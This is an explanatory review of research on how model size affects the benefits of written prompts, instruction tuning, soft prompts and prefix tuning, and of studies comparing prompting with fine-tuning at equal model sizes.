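An alignment tax is a loss of ability caused by making a model behave well. Askell and colleagues measured it by giving models ordinary tasks with and without the prompt. On two tests of writing Python functions, the prompt made small models significantly worse but the 13B and 52B models noticeably better. On LAMBADA, the prompt lowered scores slightly, and the loss depended little on model size. The evidence that prompts harm small models but not large ones therefore comes mainly from the coding tests.

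The researchers guessed that the long prompt confused the small models. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and two other features of the experiment could have contributed.

The prompted models also saw each task in a different format. For Python functions, a person asked for help, the assistant replied that it had tested the function and knew it was correct, and the model then had to write the code. A small model might have struggled with this exchange even without the 4,600-word prompt. Askell and colleagues found that formatting changed LAMBADA scores much more than the prompt did.

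Second, the coding tests used models with extra training on 100 billion tokens of Python code. The large models could evidently still understand a conversation after this training, but the small ones may have lost some of that ability.

A short system prompt for a present-day small model may not have the same drawback, because the 2021 models had not been trained as assistants and their prompt was longer than many magazine articles.

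### Asking a model to avoid bias

Anthropic later tested much shorter instructions on models it had trained as assistants. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, to avoid stereotypes and discrimination. All had been fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people prefer. The researchers concluded that the ability to follow these requests emerges at 22 billion parameters.

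In one test, a question describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a taxi, and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text gives no clue, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. Without instructions, the 175B model often relied on stereotypes. Asking it for an unbiased answer cut its bias score by about 43%, and having it first reason about how to avoid bias cut the score by about 84%.

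But the models below 22B had bias scores close to zero even without the instruction to be unbiased. They had almost nothing to correct, so their failure to improve is not evidence that they couldn't follow the instruction. A test about admitting students to a law class had the same problem. Models below 52B treated Black and white applicants about equally, with or without the instruction. The 52B model was about 15% less likely to admit Black applicants than white applicants without the instruction and about 5% more likely with it, so the instruction led it to overcorrect.

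The evidence for a threshold comes mostly from the remaining test, in which the models filled in a pronoun for someone such as a nurse. Without the instruction, the choices of models at every size followed the real share of women in each occupation, with a correlation of about 0.6. The instruction could therefore have lowered the correlation at any size, but it did so only in models of 22B and above.

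In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on seven models between 355 million and 70 billion parameters. They found improvements from 3.8B upwards, including at small sizes where Anthropic's models had not improved. The 3.8B model, Microsoft's Phi-3, did better on the stereotype questions than every Llama 2 model they tested, including the 70B, which they attribute to Phi-3's safety training.

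Their new threshold of 3.8B is no more reliable than the old one. The instruction did not help the three models below that size, but these were two versions of GPT-2, from 2019, and the base version of OLMo 1B, none of which had been trained as assistants. Phi-3 had been, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of training. The GPT-2 models could not even answer in the required format.

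Success here also doesn't require moral understanding. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of outside feedback when correcting themselves. That may not matter much to someone who only needs a model to follow a rule, but it matters more if the rule is vague and the model has to work out what it implies.

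### Instruction tuning moves the threshold

At first, instruction tuning also seemed to be a method for large models. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) applied it to Google's LaMDA models and called the result FLAN. They turned existing datasets into instructions, trained the models on some kinds of task, and tested them on others.

The 68B and 137B models improved substantially on the unseen tasks, while the 422M, 2B and 8B models got worse. Wei, Bosma and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 tasks had used up the small models' capacity, but the large models had enough left to learn to follow instructions in general.

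Results from Google's Flan-T5 models, from 2022, suggest that this is not the whole explanation, since it implies that training small models on more tasks should make them worse. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, trained five sizes of T5 on between 8 and more than 1,800 tasks. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, which was not among the training tasks. Only the smallest model did best with fewer than all the tasks. The next size up, with roughly 250 million parameters, was still improving when all the tasks were included.

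This result shows that a model with far fewer than 8B parameters can benefit from training on many more than 40 tasks. It does not establish exactly why the small FLAN models got worse, because T5 differs from LaMDA in its design and earlier training.

Longpre and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates the effect of training from the effect of size much more cleanly. They instruction-tuned the same 3B model on different data collections and tested each version on MMLU with and without worked examples in the prompt. The table includes OPT-IML, a 175B model from another group, for comparison.

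| Model and training | Without examples | With examples | Gain from examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, full Flan 2022 collection | 50.3% | 52.4% | +2.1 |
| 3B, Flan 2022 without few-shot prompts | 47.3% | 38.7% | −8.6 |
| 3B, Flan 2021 collection | 41.4% | 34.8% | −6.6 |
| 3B, P3++ collection | 46.1% | 34.1% | −12.0 |
| 3B, Super-Natural Instructions | 35.6% | 31.1% | −4.5 |
| 175B, OPT-IML | 49.1% | 47.1% | −2.0 |

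Examples in the prompt hurt the 3B model after every kind of training except the full 2022 collection. Removing the few-shot prompts from that collection turned a small gain from examples into a loss of almost 9 points. Someone who tested only the other versions might reasonably have concluded that a 3B model is too small to learn from examples. The model trained on the full collection also beat OPT-IML, which is 58 times its size.

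Training on both kinds of prompt improved results with each. Longpre and colleagues had expected a trade-off, especially for small models.

Training had a similar effect on chain of thought. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the 3B model scored 26.2% when it answered an instruction directly and 33.9% when it reasoned first. Without chain-of-thought examples in its training data, it scored 18.2% either way. Under the usual rule, a model with only 3 billion parameters should get no benefit from reasoning first. When the prompt contained worked examples, however, reasoning lowered the fully trained model's score from 39.3% to 35.2%.

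### How much was due to size

Size matters even when training is held constant. Anthropic's seven models from 2021 were all trained on the same text, and the models in its bias study were trained on the same human feedback. In both cases, larger models generally responded more to the prompt's instructions, so poor training doesn't explain all of the old pattern.

The minimum sizes reported for chain of thought (100 billion parameters), correcting bias (22 billion) and instruction tuning (more than 8 billion) apply to particular models trained in particular ways. They are not a good reason to avoid prompting a small model today.

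Recent results on instruction tuning are almost the reverse of FLAN's. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models on identifying what a user's message asks for, with no examples. In all six clean comparisons, the instruction-tuned model beat its base version, by between 0.012 and 0.095 on a combined score. The tuned version of Qwen2.5 3B scored 0.632, ahead of the base version of Qwen2.5 7B at 0.600. Below 9B, tuning predicted performance better than size did. However, these results cover a single, fairly simple kind of task, and companies' training data may include similar tasks, which FLAN's researchers took care to exclude.

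There may still be a model size below which training helps less. The smallest T5 model stopped benefiting from additional tasks before the others did. In Qwen's IFEval results for Qwen3.5, reasoning before answering raised the 2B model's score a great deal but lowered the 0.8B model's. That is consistent with a limit around 1B for this family and test, but the two models may also have been trained differently.

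Models well below 1B parameters can learn to rely on their prompts. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) fine-tuned small models to extract relationships from text, such as who is married to whom. It compared models trained and tested with two worked examples in the prompt to models trained and tested with none. The examples raised a 360M model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false answers, by 14 to 21 points. The 3B models gained less than 2 points on average, excluding two cases in which a 3B model had failed without examples. The smallest model gained the most from the examples, but only after training had taught it to use them.

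## Soft prompts and model size

*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* trained small models to use their prompts. Prompt tuning instead leaves the model fixed and trains the prompt. In 2021, Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning only in a model with about 11 billion parameters. However, small models can do much better when trained vectors go into every layer, and results on soft prompts are a poor guide to prompts in words. The finding therefore doesn't show that small models respond poorly to prompts in general.

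### How prompt tuning works

A model converts an input of n tokens into a matrix X with n rows, one vector per token. Prompt tuning stacks a second matrix P, with p rows of the same width, on top of X to make [P; X], which has p + n rows. The model then processes [P; X] as if the input began with p extra tokens.

For each training example with a correct output Y, the program computes

loss = −log Pr(Y | [P; X])

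which is low when the model gives the correct output a high probability. The program then works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each number in P moved slightly, and adjusts only P to lower the loss.

Prompt tuning still takes computation because gradients have to pass back through every frozen layer to reach P, but it saves a lot of memory. Lialin and colleagues measured 30 GB for prompt tuning an 11B model, compared with 105 GB for full fine-tuning.

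The 11B model's vectors have 4,096 entries each, so a prompt of 100 vectors has

100 × 4,096 = 409,600 trainable numbers

or about 0.0037% of the total. The smallest model that Lester and colleagues used has 77 million parameters and vectors of width 512. The same prompt length gives it 51,200 trainable numbers, about 0.066% of the total. The larger model therefore has more numbers to train, but they are a much smaller share of the whole.

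### The result at 11 billion parameters

Lester and colleagues trained prompts for five sizes of Google's T5 model: 77M, 248M, 783M, 2.8B and 11B. They trained a separate prompt for each of the eight SuperGLUE tasks, for 30,000 steps of 32 examples each. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the full models, both with a separate copy for each task and with a single copy trained on all tasks together.

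Prompt tuning scored lower than fine-tuning in the smaller models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. At 11 billion parameters, prompt tuning matched even the stronger, multi-task version of fine-tuning, with an average score of 90.5.

The soft prompts were still useful to small models. With one, the 783M model beat GPT-3 175B, which is more than 220 times its size and was given worked examples in its context. The comparison favours the soft prompt, which had learned from whole training sets, such as the 9,427 yes/no questions in BoolQ, while GPT-3 had only those examples. When Lester and colleagues gave GPT-3's written prompts to their T5 models, the models scored far below GPT-3 models of similar size.

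Keeping the model's weights fixed may also help with unfamiliar material. When models were trained on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested on questions about textbooks, prompt tuning scored 66.8 and full fine-tuning scored 54.3. On five other datasets, however, the two methods were within 2 points of each other, and fine-tuning scored higher on two.

### Size or sensitivity?

Lester and colleagues also varied the settings one at a time and found that these mattered much more for small models than for the 11B model.

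The prompts tested had 1, 5, 20, 100 or 150 vectors. Most models needed more than one vector to do well, and gained little beyond 20. The 11B model did well with a single vector, which has 4,096 numbers. That is less than a tenth as many as in the 77M model's standard prompt, so the large model's advantage was not simply that its prompt had more numbers to train.

The starting values of the vectors mattered too. Lester and colleagues tried starting from random numbers, the vectors of common words, and the vectors of the possible answers, such as "true" and "false". Starting from the answers worked best. The differences were large in small models but vanished at 11B parameters.

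The third setting was the model's earlier training. Google had trained T5 to fill gaps in text, with special markers showing where the gaps were. Every output began with a marker, and the model had never had to continue ordinary text. Fine-tuning can easily remove the tendency to produce markers, but a prompt has to override it. Lester and colleagues therefore trained the models for up to 100,000 more steps on continuing ordinary text, about 10% of the length of the original training.

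Without the extra training, the 248M, 783M and 2.8B models did worse than the 77M model. On many tasks they scored zero because they never learned to output a valid label. The 11B model did well even without the extra training.

Part of the small models' disadvantage therefore came from how the researchers trained them and their prompts. But size still mattered, because the small models lagged even in the main comparison, which used 100 vectors, answer labels as starting values and the full extra training.

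We can't tell from these results whether no good soft prompts existed for the small models or training failed to find them. If good prompts did exist, a better training procedure might be enough; otherwise, a small model would need some other method.

### Vectors in every layer

Another possibility is that the vectors were in the wrong place. A soft prompt adds trained vectors only at the input, and the frozen model computes the activations at those positions in later layers. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which came out slightly earlier, trained separate vectors for every layer. Training only the input vectors reduced performance significantly. Lialin and colleagues note that with vectors in every layer, the method came close to the performance of full fine-tuning on a model with fewer than 1 billion parameters.

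In *P-Tuning v2*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2021) adapted this method to language-understanding tasks and tested it on models with 335M to 10B parameters. The table gives the scores, in percent, on BoolQ, which has yes/no questions, and MultiRC, a reading test whose questions can have several right answers.

| Model | BoolQ: fine-tuned | BoolQ: input only | BoolQ: every layer | MultiRC: fine-tuned | MultiRC: input only | MultiRC: every layer |
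|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT 335M | 77.7 | 67.2 | 75.8 | 70.5 | 59.6 | 70.6 |
| RoBERTa 355M | 86.9 | 62.3 | 84.8 | 85.7 | 59.9 | 82.5 |
| GLM 2B | 88.3 | 79.7 | 87.0 | 84.1 | 77.5 | 84.4 |
| GLM 10B | 88.7 | 88.8 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.1 | 88.1 |

In the 10B model, vectors at the input alone nearly matched fine-tuning, which supports the original finding in a different model family. They did much worse in smaller models. With them, RoBERTa scored 62.3% on BoolQ, almost exactly the 62.2% it would have scored by always answering yes. Vectors in every layer raised its score to 84.8%, about two points below fine-tuning.

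The contrast was greater when the model had to mark the words in a passage that answer a question, as in SQuAD. A 750M model scored 19.0 with vectors only in the input, 95.7 with vectors in every layer and 95.5 after fine-tuning. The 335M model scored 86.0 with vectors in every layer, against 91.1 after fine-tuning. Vectors in every layer therefore roughly match fine-tuning from about 330 million parameters on the simpler tasks, but not on every test.

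Adding vectors to every layer also increases the number of trainable parameters, to between 0.1% and 3% of the model's total. But the vectors' position seems to matter separately from their number. In the 335M model, which has 24 layers, adding vectors to later layers helped more than adding the same number to earlier ones. On one task, vectors in the last eight layers did nearly as well as vectors in all 24.

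Liu and colleagues also replaced the model's usual word output with a small trained classifier, which could have improved the results. To test this, they restored the word output, and the BoolQ score fell only from 84.8% to 84.6%.

The weights of these small models were frozen, so the models must already have had most of the ability the tasks needed, but input vectors alone failed to bring it out. This suggests that the 10B threshold is mostly a limit on how well input vectors can steer a small model, and much less on what the model can do.

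However, most of the small models in these tests read a whole text at once and label it rather than writing replies, and each had a full set of labelled examples to learn from. So we can't conclude that a prefix would reliably give a small chat model a new manner or a set of rules.

### Small models under equal conditions

Soft prompts do less well in comparisons that give every method the same training. Lialin and colleagues tested 14 methods on three sizes of T5, using three SuperGLUE tasks and news summarisation. Some of their average scores are below.

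| Method | 0.7B | 3B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 8.97 | 8.38 | Not reported |
| Prefix tuning | 45.05 | 48.90 | 51.93 |
| LoRA (two matrices per attention layer) | 67.42 | 75.49 | 76.20 |
| Full fine-tuning | 67.22 | 74.83 | 73.25 |

Prompt tuning never beat a baseline that always gives the same answer. Scores can be this low because the models had to write out their answers, and a badly trained model may never write a valid label.

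The training was very short, though. One task had 2,490 training examples, so three passes in batches of 32 come to about 230 steps. The highest learning rate (the step-size setting) was 0.001. Lester and colleagues used 30,000 steps and a learning rate of 0.3. Lialin and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours methods that learn quickly. Their result shows that prompt tuning is slow and sensitive to its settings, which matters to anyone with limited time, but it doesn't measure how well a well-trained soft prompt can perform in a small model.

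Prefix tuning also falls short of full fine-tuning in this table, by more than 20 points at every size, and the gap is about the same at 0.7B and 11B. Liu and colleagues had tuned the method more carefully, for example by choosing a different prompt length for each task.

Training a prefix's vectors directly can be unstable, so *Prefix-Tuning* used a small extra network to generate them during training and then discarded it. In *Revisiting Prefix-tuning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue that using this network is a key reason the method can match fine-tuning. The network gives related vectors a shared structure, so training can find good values from fewer examples. Liu and colleagues found that it consistently improved results on some datasets but had little or negative effect on others.

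Models far below 330M parameters have received less attention. *A Study of Prompt Tuning on Small Language Models(SLMs)*, a master's dissertation (Narkadamilli, 2026), compared nine existing approaches and one new one on models of 14M to 125M parameters. One test, RTE, measures whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and guessing scores about 50%. On this test, a 60M-parameter T5 model scored 67.9% after full fine-tuning, 50.5% with P-Tuning v2 and 45.1% with prompt tuning.

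The other results were mixed. On a test of word meanings, P-Tuning v2 and full fine-tuning both scored about 64% with a 14M model. On MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases, prompt tuning reached an F1 score of 0.81 with a 110M model, the same score a model would get by always answering "paraphrase". P-Tuning v2 reached 0.86 and full fine-tuning 0.90.

Most of these figures come from a single run with two or three passes through the data, and the RTE test has 277 questions. The figures are weak evidence that soft prompts can't work in models below 125M parameters, but good evidence that they don't work reliably there without more effort.

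Recent attempts to improve soft prompts mostly change how they are trained or what they depend on. Narkadamilli's method adjusts the prompt to each input. Over three runs, this raised accuracy on RTE from 47.1% to 53.6%, still barely above guessing.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, treated the vectors of a soft prompt as points in space. During training, they measured how far apart the points were when they joined into clusters, and how many loops they formed. On a test of maths word problems, this distance had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy, and prompts with fewer loops tended to do better. Adding a penalty for unhelpful arrangements made training faster and improved the results. The correlation is hard to interpret, because the points start close together and both their spacing and the model's accuracy may simply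 change as training goes on.

### What a prefix can and cannot change

Soft prompts may have limits beyond the difficulty of training them. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) proved that a prefix cannot make some changes, however well it is trained. Their argument concerns attention, the part of a model that moves information between tokens.

At each position, an attention head gives a weight to every position it can use. The weights add up to 1, and the head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. If A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, and v_j is the vector from position j, the output is

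t_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

Now add one prefix vector, which contributes v_s and gets a weight of a_i. Since the weights must still add up to 1, all the others shrink by the same factor, and the output becomes

a_i v_s + (1 − a_i) t_i

Suppose a customer writes "I bought these shoes in March", and an attention head gives "shoes" a weight of 0.6 and "March" 0.3. If the prefix takes half of the attention, these weights fall to 0.3 and 0.15. "Shoes" still has twice the weight of "March", and no prefix can change that ratio in this head. Fine-tuning can change it because it alters the matrices that produce the weights.

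The prefix also pushes the output in a fixed direction, towards v_s. The customer's message changes only the strength of the push. A longer prefix can mix several directions, but Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes made little use of this. How attention was divided among the prefix vectors hardly varied with the input.

Petrov and colleagues illustrated the limit of prefix tuning with a small model trained to sort numbers in ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but prefix tuning did not. The number of trainable parameters was not the only obstacle, since fine-tuning an equally small number of weights can be enough to learn a new task. They concluded that prompts and prefixes can bring out and combine skills a model already has, but cannot teach it a completely new one.

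Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They treat a prompt as evidence about which task the model has been given. A pretrained model can use that evidence to adapt quickly to the kinds of task it was trained on. For some other tasks, even the best possible prompt is not enough, and only changing the weights helps.

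The attention argument has a gap, though, because the ratios stay fixed only if the layer's inputs stay the same, which is guaranteed only in the first layer. The prefix changes what later layers receive, so their attention can shift. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes could substantially change attention patterns in language models even when performance was poor, and therefore questions whether fixed attention is the reason prefix tuning does badly.

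They point instead to the length of the prefix relative to the input. A relatively short prefix receives little attention, so it has little effect. A longer one receives more, but the equation shows that less of the original output t_i remains as a_i rises. If this is right, a prefix that works well on short messages could fail on long ones.

### Proofs that a prompt can do almost anything

Other proofs seem to show the opposite. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that a soft prompt can make a suitable frozen transformer approximate any function in a broad class. The review *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) describes a related proof that a prefix needs only one attention head to do this.

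In these proofs, a "suitable" transformer is one whose weights are chosen to make the prompt work. Someone adapting a real model has to take the weights as they are, and the 2023 paper also identified cases in which prompt tuning cannot teach a given pretrained transformer a task. A proof that the right vectors exist also doesn't show that training can find them, as the 2025 review points out.

Petrov and colleagues also proved a similar result. They constructed a transformer in which a single trained vector can produce any sequence of tokens, up to a fixed length. The vector stores the answer, and the model only has to read it out. This needs no new attention pattern, so it is consistent with the limit they proved. They argue that ordinary trained models don't behave like this.

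Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed the need to choose the weights. They proved that a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions if it has the right soft prompt. Their construction copies an old statistical method that estimates an unknown value by averaging known ones, with more weight on those nearby:

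estimate at x = Σ w_i y_i ÷ Σ w_i, where w_i = exp(−‖x − x_i‖² ÷ 2h²)

Here the x_i are points with known values y_i, and h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Attention also computes an average with exponential weights, so Hsu and Lai could solve for prompt vectors that make the two averages nearly equal. Each prompt vector stores one known point and its value.

This is another kind of lookup table, and it can need a huge number of entries. For a fairly smooth function on a ten-dimensional space, the error bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/6), where n is the number of prompt vectors, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many vectors. The input here is also a single vector, so there are no words whose relative attention would need to change.

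None of these theories gives a minimum model size. But if prompts mostly bring out skills a model already has, a larger model should benefit more because it has more skills to bring out. This could explain part, but not all, of why prompt tuning improves with model size, since some small models already had the skills and needed vectors in every layer to use them.

### What this means for prompts in words

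Every written prompt has an equivalent soft prompt, the matrix of vectors for its tokens, but most soft prompts have no written equivalent. If no soft prompt of 20 vectors can make a model do something, no 20-token instruction can either. The limit on attention ratios therefore applies to written prompts too.

The successes of soft prompts don't carry over to written prompts in the same way. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers in response to written prompts of reasonable length. They explain that this doesn't contradict the universality proofs, because those use soft prompts or specially constructed transformers.

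They also proved that finding the best written prompt is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. This matters for software that searches for prompts automatically, but it has little bearing on how hard it is for a person to write a good sentence about refunds, since the person doesn't need the best possible token sequence.

Their results on prompt length also describe extremes. If an answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt has little effect on the average probability of the answer's tokens. One reason is that there are far fewer short prompts than long answers, so short prompts can't pick out every long answer. But most users want an answer that already has a fairly high probability under the model, and a few words may be enough to select it. At the other extreme, if the prompt is long enough, the model tends to give the same answer to all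 questions that have the same length and the same last token. The proofs don't establish how long the prompt would have to be for this to happen in a real model.

Statistical bounds require many more test cases for an optimised prompt than for one written in advance to guarantee that it will do about as well on new cases. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a bound from Yu and colleagues requires about 176,000 cases to guarantee a difference of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. It requires so many because it covers every possible 20-token prompt, including any that a search has fitted to those cases. For one prompt written before anyone looks at the cases, a standard bound requires fewer than 200.

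The failures of soft prompts are even weaker evidence about written prompts. Prompt tuning may do badly in a small model because of the starting values, the step size or the number of training steps, and a written instruction has none of these. The T5 models in the 2021 experiments also had not been instruction-tuned, and Longpre and colleagues found that instruction tuning can greatly change how a T5 model responds to written prompts.

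Soft prompts also differ from written prompts in that they are learned from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, which makes them closer to fine-tuning than to instructions. Lester and colleagues found that the vectors they had trained for BoolQ were often close to words such as "science" and "technology", and about a fifth of BoolQ's questions are about nature and science. The prompt may have primed the model for that subject, although nobody had written it down. A written instruction contains only what its writer thought to include, and it depends on the model having learned what the words mean.

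The 10-billion figure describes how well one training method worked, with vectors only at the input, on models from 2021 and earlier. It is not a minimum size for written guidance. If a shop trains a soft prompt for a 1B model and gets poor results, it would still have to try a sentence about checking the order date to find out whether the model follows it.

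## Prompting and fine-tuning compared at the same size

Few studies compare prompting and fine-tuning fairly. To do so, researchers have to use the same model and the same examples for both methods, put similar effort into optimizing each, and test them on the same kind of data.

Many studies compare a small fine-tuned model with a large prompted one. This helps a company decide which of the two to deploy, but it can't show which method is better. If the small model loses, its size may be the reason, and even if it wins, fine-tuning the large model might have worked better still.

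Several early studies concluded that fine-tuned models perform worse than prompted ones on unfamiliar data. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) pointed out that most of these studies had compared fine-tuned models of about 350 million parameters with much larger prompted models, such as GPT-3, which is 500 times that size.

### The same 16 examples

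Mosbach and colleagues used seven of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. They gave each model 16 labelled examples, either in its prompt or as training data, and repeated this with ten different sets of examples.

The examples came from RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, or from MNLI, a similar dataset. The researchers then tested the models on new questions from the same dataset and on HANS, a set of questions that tests whether models rely on shared words. "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", but a model that relies only on shared words will answer that it does.

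The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning minus accuracy with prompting, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean that fine-tuning did better.

| Model | RTE examples, RTE test | RTE examples, HANS test | MNLI examples, MNLI test | MNLI examples, HANS test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | +8 | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| 2.7B | +8 | +3 | +8 | +1 |
| 6.7B | +1 | +12 | −1 | +9 |
| 13B | 0 | +11 | −3 | +8 |
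| 30B | +1 | −2 | −6 | 0 |

In the two smaller models, fine-tuning did better than prompting on familiar questions. Both methods did badly on HANS, which is the only reason they look about equal there. At 6.7B and 13B, the methods were close on familiar questions, but fine-tuning did much better on HANS. At 30B, fine-tuning no longer had an advantage on HANS, and prompting did better on MNLI.

These averages don't support the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning beat prompting in the 30B model on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning does look better on HANS if the researchers use HANS scores to decide which stage of training to keep. Its advantage in the 30B model then becomes 6 points with RTE examples and 10 with MNLI, but prompting gets no similar help from HANS scores. Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 HANS examples were enough to pick a good stage, but that is still three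 times as many labelled examples as each method was supposed to have.

Comparing prompting and fine-tuning at different model sizes can be misleading about which generalises better. In the same experiment, with RTE examples, the prompted 30B model beat the fine-tuned 125M model on HANS by 11 points but lost to the fine-tuned 6.7B model by 2 points.

Results were similar for Pythia, another family of models. With RTE examples, fine-tuning scored higher than prompting on HANS, by 8 points at 6.9B parameters and 6 points at 12B. Training with LoRA gave about the same results as training every weight.

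Mosbach and colleagues wanted to compare the two methods without instruction tuning, so none of these models had it. Longpre and colleagues found that instruction tuning can make worked examples helpful where they had been harmful, so a current 7B assistant might make much better use of 16 examples than OPT 6.7B did.

In the smallest models, prompting may not work at all. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, put five labelled film reviews in the prompt for each of three versions of GPT-2 and asked the models to classify new reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy was between 48.5% and 53.5%, about the same as guessing. After fine-tuning, it was between 82% and 87%.

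Those last figures are surprisingly high for models trained on five reviews, and somebody should replicate them before relying on them. Raja and Vats also found that changing the labels from "positive" and "negative" to "good" and "bad" hurt the prompted models' performance but not that of the fine-tuned ones. But the fine-tuned models were classifiers that only had to pick one of two classes, while the prompted models had to write the right word.

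### Learning from a document

A shop may also want its model to learn from a handbook. Suppose the handbook says "Priya handles damaged goods", and a customer asks who handles damaged goods. A model with the handbook in its context can look up the sentence, but a model trained on the handbook may have learned only to complete "Priya handles" with "damaged goods", and not to name Priya when asked about damaged goods.

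*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers either put a training set in the model's context or fine-tuned the model on it. One set described fictional celebrities, and for some of them the name always came before the description. The researchers then gave the model one of those descriptions and four possible names.

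The model was almost always right with the data in context but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, although guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model tended to pick the names of other celebrities, which had come after descriptions in the training data.

Other tests used made-up words so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. A training sentence might state that "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model was tested on whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. Context again did better than fine-tuning, though by a smaller margin, and it did much better on syllogisms. On the largest of these datasets, 2,200 short documents about invented categories, context had a moderate advantage, which almost disappeared for categories that the documents gave only one fact about.

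A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, however, did worse on some of the tests, including syllogisms, with the documents in context than after ordinary fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues regard this as consistent with earlier evidence that small models learn inefficiently from context. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, and a long context full of nonsense words is a hard test. Even the larger model did much worse on the celebrity questions when nonsense words replaced the names.

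Fine-tuning improved a lot when the researchers had a language model read the training set and write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions that followed from it, then added these to the training set. For the shop, that would mean adding "Damaged goods go to Priya". Fine-tuning on the expanded set beat ordinary fine-tuning at both model sizes, and often beat putting the documents in context. Some of fine-tuning's weakness therefore comes from training on facts stated in only one way.

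These findings are compatible with those of Mosbach and colleagues because the two studies tested different tasks. Mosbach and colleagues' models had to learn how to label pairs of sentences, and each question contained everything needed to answer it. Lampinen and colleagues' models had to combine or rearrange new facts, which is easier when the facts are in the prompt.

### A scaling law for fine-tuning

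Sixteen examples are very few for fine-tuning, which can use millions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, studied how its results depend on the amount of data and the size of the model. They trained their own models, from 1B to 16B, and fine-tuned them to translate from English into German or Chinese and to summarise news. The results fitted this formula fairly well:

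loss = A ÷ (X^α × D^β) + E

A lower loss is better. X is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the loss falls as X and D grow. A is a constant that sets the scale, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and dataset became. Zhang and colleagues fitted these values separately for each task and method.

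X^α and D^β are multiplied together, so doubling the data removes the same share of the avoidable loss (the part above E) in a model of any size. For full fine-tuning on German, α is 0.52 and β is 0.15. Doubling the model's size therefore cuts the avoidable loss by about 30% (2^(−0.52) ≈ 0.70), while doubling the data cuts it by about 10% (2^(−0.15) ≈ 0.90).

The table gives the exponents for German, Chinese and summarisation, in that order.

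| Method | Model size (α) | Fine-tuning data (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.52, 0.34, 0.24 | 0.15, 0.14, 0.087 |
| LoRA | 0.36, 0.31, 0.11 | 0.081, 0.025, 0.03 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.40, 0.33, 0.10 | 0.051, 0.015, 0.025 |

With every method and task, increasing model size helped more than increasing the data by the same proportion. So large models benefit from fine-tuning too, not just small ones. More data helped full fine-tuning most. LoRA and prompt tuning depend more on what the frozen model learned in pretraining. Their results came much closer to those of full fine-tuning in larger models, as Lester and colleagues had found for soft prompts.

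Zhang and colleagues also used the formula with other quantities as X. More pretraining data usually helped less than a larger model. Adding trainable parameters to LoRA or the soft prompt hardly helped. The largest exponent was 0.0044, so doubling the number of trainable parameters removed at most 0.3% of the avoidable loss.

The exponents are not fully comparable across methods, because those for LoRA and prompt tuning come from datasets of up to 100,000 examples, while those for full fine-tuning come from datasets of 100,000 or more. The researchers also chose the training settings using the 1B model and kept them for every size. For Chinese, the formula predicted the 16B model's results badly with LoRA and prompt tuning, partly because that model's pretraining had been unstable.

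The law also doesn't cover written prompts, so it can help someone choose between kinds of training, but not between training a model and prompting it.

### A fine-tuned model against larger prompted ones

Some of the best evidence for fine-tuning comes from a commercial tool, built by the software company ServiceNow, that turns a request in ordinary language into an automated workflow, such as one that finds every open incident assigned to an inactive user. *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues, 2025) compares a fine-tuned 12B model, slightly too big to count as small here, with larger prompted models on this task.

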